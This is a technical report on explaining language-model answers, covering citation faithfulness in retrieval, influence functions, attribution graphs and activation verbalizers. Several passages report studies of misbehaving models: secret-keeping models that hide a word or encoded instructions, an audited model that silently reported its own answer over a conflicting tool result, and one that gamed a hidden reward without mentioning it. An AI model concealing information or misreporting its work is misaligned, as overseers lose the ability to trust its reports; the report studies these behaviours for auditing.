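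In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and affected it. A model might answer from memory and then cite whichever passage fits, which they call post-rationalisation. To test for this, they copied a short phrase from a model's answer into another passage and ran the model again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

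Those figures lacked a control run on the same prompt without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, the model Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. They then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

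Planting four words in a passage moved the citation to it for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the model didn't cite those passages for those claims. This comparison matters more for passages that the answer already cited for some other sentence. The model cited these 100% of the time before planting and 79–90% of the time after, so the high rate after planting isn't evidence that the planted words attracted the citations.

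Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None did measurably better, and the experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to cite what it used.

The planting test catches citations that follow wording instead of evidence, but its rate doesn't measure the share of citations whose documents the model didn't rely on. A citation that doesn't change in the test may still have been added after the model reached its answer. And a text about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" contains part of the claim, so citing it has some basis.

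Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. For *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped activations in Llama-3.1-8B between prompts with a relevant document and prompts with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, and the activation at the answer itself was not among the most influential. Amplifying the components involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can produce the citation by a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. They tested one small model on short factual questions.

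The most direct way to check whether a model relied on a piece of information is to remove it and ask again. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this with answers that users suggested in their questions. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four tries when it was removed. They had eleven frontier models list what they had relied on at the end of each answer. Nine of the models named an influential suggestion in 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 71% and 55% of cases, but they also named suggestions that had made no difference, in 65% and 23% of cases.

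Training on the results of such removals raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, from 0.49, about the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.86. On passages written to argue for a wrong answer, a kind of text the training hadn't included, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Zhou and colleagues still advise rerunning the model without each piece of information when the stakes are high.

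### From the answer back to the training data

If nothing in the prompt accounts for an answer, the model probably learned it in training. The ideal test would delete one training example, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Nobody can do that for billions of examples, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

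I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- **z and z′** are the training example and the answer that the auditor wants to explain.
- **L** is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability.
- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It has one number for each weight in the model, and shows in which direction the example pushes that weight during training. **∇L(z′)** is the same for the answer.
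- **H** is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they would move, given the pull of all the other examples.

A large positive score means that training on the example would change the weights in much the same way as training on the answer, so deleting the example should make the answer less likely.

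Influence can be calculated by hand for a model whose single weight is its prediction for every case and whose loss is half the squared error. After training on 100 examples that average 3, the weight is 3. The gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 for a training example with the value 6, and 3 − 5 = −2 for a query whose true value is 5. The curvature is 1, so the influence is (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6. Dividing by the 100 training examples gives a predicted increase of 0.060 in the loss on the query if this example is deleted. Retraining on the other 99 examples moves the weight to 2.97 and raises the loss by 0.061.

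The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, it has 10¹⁸ entries and is far too large to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which neural network training rarely reaches. Practical methods therefore approximate the formula. GradSim leaves out the curvature and compares compressed gradients, TrackStar estimates the curvature from correlations among gradients, and K-FAC builds it layer by layer from much smaller matrices.

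### Checking influence by retraining

Researchers can compare the predictions with actual results when a model takes little compute to retrain. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B repeatedly, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the fine-tuning data. They then correlated the actual losses on test questions with the losses that each method had predicted. Two leading approximations did no better than guessing, while Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, reached a correlation of 0.97.

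MAGIC works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate exactly how a tiny change in the emphasis on each example would have altered the result, without approximating the Hessian. Tracing each answer takes three to five times as much computing as the training itself. The predictions get worse as more data is removed, because they extrapolate in a straight line from the full dataset. The 0.97 applies to fine-tuning with the starting weights and data order held fixed, so it is little evidence of how well MAGIC could trace a fact to the trillions of words in a large model's first round of training.

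The amount of computation matters most to an auditor with hundreds of answers to explain. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of many answers, so in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) estimate the scores for all the answers from a few well-chosen mixtures. Their method outperformed the alternatives given equal compute, on a language model with only 92 million weights.

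Deleting random examples is also a less demanding test than deleting the top-ranked ones, which an auditor would act on. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applied the more demanding test to 15 grammatical patterns. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, removing the most influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing an equal number at random. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores only weakly matched the effect of deleting or reweighting examples.

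Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact. They kept the test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right. The removed sentences clearly mattered for those items, so a good method for tracing answers to training data should rank them highly. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. The best figure for reflexives such as "himself" was 30%, and for facts it was 35% on one body of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

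Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. "The boy hurt his knee" could well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The results for facts are harder to interpret. On Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences reduced accuracy on such facts by only 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model may have learned many facts from indirect evidence, or the filter may have missed some sentences. Either way, an auditor should treat a list of influential examples as leads, and retrain without them before concluding that they caused an error.

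### Searching the training data for matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. In Sindlinger's experiment, keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly and equalled the best influence method on one more pattern, but did worse on the other patterns and on facts. Earlier studies had found keyword search better than influence functions at retrieving documents that state a fact. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much better they matched the right answer than a wrong one, which cancels the words both answers share. When they ranked by the right answer alone, keyword search improved substantially.

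Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* to search the full training data of OLMo, a family of language models, for exact matches to a model's answer. The data is public and contains about 4.6 trillion tokens. They sorted every position in that text alphabetically by what follows it, so that a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data and keeps those that are long and unusual. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each, ranked by how well they match the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

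If OLMo states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the web pages that contain the phrase and judge whether they are reliable. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. In their evaluation, an AI judge rated the relevance of the top document at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. They did not use retraining to test whether the matched documents influenced the answer.

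Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in program code and then searched for the code's sources. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another search method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

A verbatim match shows that a phrase was in the training data, which may be all that someone investigating copied text or leaked personal records needs to know. Influence functions estimate how much a training text affected the answer, and a text can affect the answer without sharing a phrase with it. Both methods require access to the training data, which developers often keep private, so they are mainly useful to developers and to auditors who are given access.

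The choice of method can be a problem when money or blame depends on whose data influenced the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others.

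## How can an explanation trace the steps inside a model?

Passage scores and influence functions connect an answer to a text, but they don't describe the computation in between. An explanation of that computation has to name intermediate results, which may appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, and someone then has to check that the model used them.

In the standard example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital. Or it might have memorised from similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

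### Why scores on the words can't settle it

Suppose one model takes the two steps and another has memorised the pair. Both answer "Austin" when the prompt contains "Dallas" and "capital", and both answer something else if either word is missing. A method that deletes words and reruns the model gets the same outputs from both models, so it must give them the same scores. Each word gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Even the pair score, which separated the two fraud models, is 1 for both. "Texas" can't get a score because it isn't in the prompt.

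The models differ on new inputs. The two-step model can answer for any town it can place in Texas, even one that never appeared near "Austin" in its training data, while the other model must have memorised the answer for that town. An auditor could learn a lot by asking about obscure towns. She could also ask which state each town is in, but a model may answer that correctly and still not use the state when it answers the combined question.

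A compliance analyst has the same problem when she asks a model which country a supplier's parent company is based in. A high score on the supplier's name doesn't show which parent company the model identified, so she can't check that step. An explanation that named the company would let her look it up.

### From neurons to readable units

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position using simple computing units called neurons. Both parts read from a running total of what earlier layers have computed at that position and add their output to it.

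It is hard to find the steps by reading neurons one at a time, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. "Texas" could activate the first neuron, "basketball" the second, and "French" both. This works well enough if a text rarely involves more than one of the three, but the first neuron is active for both Texas and French, so no single label fits it.

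Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing by rewriting an activation using a large learned dictionary. In the example, the dictionary would have three entries, one for each concept. Researchers usually call these entries features, but this report calls them units to avoid confusion with the input features that an attribution scores.

Knowing which units are active in two layers doesn't show how units in one layer affected those in the other, because the influence may pass through MLP neurons whose responses depend on all their other inputs. Transcoders solve this problem. As Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) explain in *DifFRACT*, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder can therefore replace the MLP. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*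 (2024) used both tools to make the connections between units strictly linear, so that the units' effects add up.

Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each unit reads the running total x at one layer and multiplies it by its own learned weights. If the result exceeds a threshold, it becomes the unit's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. An active unit can then contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. Training minimises:

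Σ (predicted MLP output − actual MLP output)² + λ × (penalty for active units)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second keeps the number of active units low, and λ sets the balance between them. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%, so it missed a substantial part of what the MLPs did.

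### A stand-in for the model

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a small 18-layer research model, using text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely token matched the original's in about half the cases. Errors in early layers carry over into later ones, so the replacement is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer.

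For a single prompt, the team therefore builds a more exact version, the local replacement model. It makes two corrections:

- **Errors.** At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output, as a fixed number.
- **Attention.** They record how strongly each position drew on each earlier one in the original run, and hold these attention patterns fixed. They do the same for the factors by which the model rescales its activations.

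The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

### Building the graph

An attribution graph has a node for each input token, each active unit, each reconstruction error and each likely output. An edge between two nodes shows how much the first contributed to the second:

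edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (linear influence of s on t)

The linear influence is how much t's input rises when s's activation rises by one. It sums the effects along every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another unit, including routes where attention carries information from one position to another.

With invented numbers, the edges into a "Texas" unit might look like this:

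| Source | Activation | Influence on "Texas" | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" unit | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "state" unit | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If 3.0 exceeds the unit's threshold, "Texas" has an activation of 3.0, and the next edges start from that unit. The graph is built from attributions, but it includes scores for each intermediate step as well as the input.

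An error node stands for the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder did not reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace it back or say what it represents. Here it supplies 13% of the input to "Texas".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune them. Ameisen and colleagues first convert each edge into a share of the total input to its target, ignoring signs. For example, "Dallas" supplies 67% of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to a "say Austin" unit, the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge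 in 500.

People then label each unit by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. They group units that seem to do the same job in this prompt. One unit in the Dallas graph responds to landmarks in central Texas, but it also makes the model more likely to output "Austin", so the researchers grouped it under "say Austin". The "Texas" group combines several narrower units, including one for the state's law and government. These groupings are judgments, and a sensible label isn't evidence that the model uses the concept, since Heap and colleagues' dictionaries for random networks often scored about as well as those for trained ones.

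### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found the two-step route for the Dallas prompt. The "Dallas" units, with some help from the "state" units, activate the "Texas" units. Separately, the "capital" units activate "say a capital" units, which push the model to name a capital city. The "Texas" and "say a capital" units then both raise the probability of "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" units. But the graph also contains a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", as a memorised pair would produce, so the model evidently uses both the two steps and a shortcut.

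The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" units, "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" stayed largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

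In the most informative test, they swapped the intermediate step. They ran a similar prompt about Oakland and found the units for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California". The model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with units from four other prompts:

| City in the other prompt | Units that replaced "Texas" | Strength setting | Top answer | Probability |
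|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

Without any intervention, the model answered "Austin" with a probability of 98%. Its training data is very unlikely to have linked Dallas to Constantinople as a capital, so memorised sentences can't easily explain these results. They suggest that the second step looks up the capital of whatever place the first step supplies. This ability matters when the model is asked about an unfamiliar town.

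The swaps are weaker evidence about how the model normally gets to "Austin". The researchers pushed "Texas" to −2 times its usual activation, which is more drastic than removing it, and had to set the new units to a strength of 8 for places outside the United States. The swaps show what the second step can do with a strong enough signal, but not how much of the original 98% came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut.

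Some of the effects on other units were also to be expected. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when an edge connects two units directly, changing the first nearly always changes the second as predicted, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Effects further along, especially on the answer, are a better test of the graph.

A graph can also show when an intermediate result appears. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" units there, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". An attribution for "rabbit" might give high scores to "carrot" and "grab it", but it wouldn't show that possible rhymes were active before the line was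 written. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the words.

### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model did. An auditor who needs to explain a particular answer therefore can't count on getting a useful graph.

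Attention is a major reason these graphs fail. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model drew on that word, which it probably did because the word followed an earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label "(B)" but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it can trace information from one position to another but can't explain why the model moved it. This is a serious gap for an analyst whose model has to pick the relevant passage out of a long file.

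Two later methods address this. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between units and adds the result to the graph. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) looks for the signals that cause one position to attend to another, using a single run of the original model without a replacement model.

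Error nodes can hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a harmful request in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this, but unusual inputs are often the ones auditors most want to understand.

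The graph also leaves out inactive units, even though their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has units for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why those units were off. The team found the units by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin", but making such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

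The dictionaries have faults of their own. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicate units and units that change from one training run to the next among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. A dictionary can also divide a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no unit was active on all twelve. To deal with this, they group units by hand, which takes time and may lose information.

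Making a graph easier to read can make it less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, has a path through seven units that all stand for Copenhagen. A graph built from cross-layer transcoders reduces them to units in the first layer. But the ordinary version also shows Copenhagen and Denmark units reinforcing each other over several layers, which the shorter graph leaves out. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

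Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs by removing each unit in 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later units. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72. In a separate test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original. The effects in the two models were fairly similar one layer later but much less similar after several layers, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long chains.

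Reading a graph takes a lot of work because, even after pruning, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Mazur and colleagues, who adapted the method to image generators, examined about 2,000 units, built around 150 graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each, or 7,500 to 15,000 nodes in all. Each graph took up to 40 minutes on an H100, a specialised AI chip. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that the transcoder also needs about 210 hours on one such chip for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. A fraud reviewer with a queue of alerts has no time for this, but it may be feasible for someone who audits a model once before a bank adopts it.

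Other researchers can at least try the method on models whose weights are public, using free software for building the graphs that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

### Tracing the neurons directly

The case for transcoders depends on individual neurons mixing too many concepts to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. If neurons can be used instead, researchers don't need to train a dictionary, and there are no error nodes, because neurons are parts of the model itself.

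They first tested this on grammar. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, the team used 300 pairs of examples to rank the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this preference. They kept the top-ranked neurons as the circuit and set the others to their average values. If the circuit is good, the model should still show the preference. It should lose the preference when they set the circuit's neurons to their average values instead. About 200 neurons came close to passing both tests on new sentences.

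Two changes together made circuits of neurons about as small and accurate as circuits of sparse autoencoder units. First, the team measured the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had mostly measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Second, the team replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, which freezes the non-linear parts of the model much as Anthropic's method does. RelP needs one backward pass, while the team's version of Integrated Gradients needed ten.

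Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas study on the chat version of the same Llama model. The software found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the top answer, and suppressing "Texas" again produced the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the name of the state.

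It's encouraging that a different method gave such similar results on a different model. But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for, and they set aside more than 90% of the neurons. Even a small circuit can be hard to read. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in "say Austin" responds to words ending in "un". On the grammar task, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to keep just over 80% of the model's preference. The method still holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't solve the "Aunt Sally" problem.

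### Writing the labels automatically

The same team's next project tackles the labour of grouping and labelling. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe a system that does both automatically:

1. Trace the important neurons for a set of prompts, as before.
2. Give each neuron a profile of how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output.
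3. Group neurons with similar profiles. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions go into different groups.
4. Have one language model write descriptions of each group, and have another predict the group's profile from each description alone. Keep the description that gives the best predictions.

The profiles cover the whole prompt because the words just before a neuron's activation often aren't enough to explain it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers.

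The team compared the automatic descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that people had already put together for the Dallas prompt. The second language model scored both sets of descriptions in the same way, with scores that are correlations between predicted and actual profiles. On what activates a group, the system averaged 0.77 and the expert 0.78. On how a group affects the answer, the system averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65.

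The comparison gave the system an advantage, because the system made 20 attempts and kept the one that did best on the same score. It also involved only one prompt and one expert. The score measures how well a language model can use a description to make predictions, not whether a person would understand the circuit better. Still, matching an expert on this measure is useful when the alternative is reading thousands of nodes by hand.

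The team then ran the whole system on the questions about capitals, making only choices such as the number of groups (64) by hand. On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group that the system had labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect. In a separate test, on a prompt that got around the model's safety training, changing single groups strongly affected how often the model gave harmful advice.

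Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, which an analyst might not have expected from the label alone. Other neurons must therefore carry some of the same information or provide another route to the answer.

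## Can a model's activations be put into plain language?

The automatic labels for the Dallas circuit each described one group of neurons. A more direct approach gives a whole activation to a second language model, called an activation verbalizer, which describes it in words. If this works, an analyst can read a few sentences about what the model had computed at a given word, without pruning and labelling a graph. A compliance analyst, for example, could see which parent company the model had identified before it named a country. But language models can write convincing descriptions of almost anything, so fluency isn't evidence that a description is accurate.

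### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, called the target. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, the software adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

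h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the overall sizes of the two activations. The formula rescales v to the size of h, so activations from different layers have a similar strength. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

Training requires questions with known answers, and the team used about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target was following an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about that instruction. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicted the words just before or after the passage the activations came from, which works with any text and needs no labels.

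The main tests used models trained to keep secrets. Twenty of them played a version of the game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The word was in neither the prompt nor the data used to train the model to play, so scoring the input could not have revealed it. When asked a single question, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examines the model's internals. On models that followed encoded instructions and concealed them, the oracle was right 59% of the time and the best earlier tool 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles also did at least as well as the best method that only queries the model.

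An accuracy of 21% is a large improvement, but the oracle still usually gave the wrong word. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, and it often answers when it has little evidence. An analyst therefore can't tell from an answer's wording how likely it is to be right.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found two further weaknesses. Simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by about ten points. The question can also give the oracle material for a false answer. When the team asked why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks as it did, one oracle gave an unrelated reason about a memorable brand name. Even with better training, an oracle would cover only what the analyst thinks to ask about.

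### A round trip through words

The main method in the same paper, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no questions. It consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the text must have carried information about it. Both models start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Training works as follows:

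1. Run ordinary text through the target and record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Give both models a warm start. An untrained verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text before each activation, picking out what a model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
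3. Have the verbalizer write a description of each activation h, and have the reconstructor turn it into an estimate ĥ. The reconstruction loss is the average of |h − ĥ|², the squared distance between the two.
4. Adjust the reconstructor's weights by ordinary gradient training to reduce the loss.
5. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The reward is the negative of the reconstruction error.

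For the open models, step 5 compares several descriptions of the same activation. Suppose three descriptions lead to errors of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.11. The average is 0.17, so the update makes the first description, whose error is above average, less likely and the other two more likely. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

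The team reports progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average |h − ĥ|²) / (average |h − mean activation|²)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training. FVE measures how closely the reconstructions match the activations, so an FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the statements in the text are true.

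The loss also doesn't require the words to have their ordinary meanings, so the two models could in principle develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

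Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Once trained, the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which parts to examine.

### Two cases from an audit

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The auditors had noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

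The model might have noticed the tool's error and silently corrected it, or it might have relied on an answer it already had. An attribution could show that "492" had little effect on the report, but not that the model had worked out 491 earlier, because 491 was not in the input. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer in its report. Words about deception and incorrectness appeared only at the token where the model gave the conflicting answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

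They checked this with an attribution graph. Units for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. The tool's output activated an "ends in 92" unit, but the earlier answer had more influence on the report. This is good evidence that the model calculated the answer early, since the graph doesn't depend on the verbalizer. The graph doesn't test the words about deception, so their interpretation depends only on the NLA.

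In the second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian example, the prompt mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests the word wasn't the trigger. The researchers also counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

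The model seemed to be treating the user as a non-native English speaker on very little evidence. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining without them would directly test whether they caused the behaviour, but the find shows that a description can be useful even when it proves nothing by itself. An analyst using an oracle would have had to think of asking whether the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, and the question might have prompted a yes.

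### Editing the description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should allow a researcher to change the output in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied by suppressing units. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's text referred repeatedly to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the reconstructor on both versions. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other gave a direction, which they added to the model's activation at the line break:

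Δ = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

The second line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When the intervention was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, a stricter test, had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning.

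Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description taken at the end of the formula and applied the resulting push. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push, although the edit didn't name any number. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

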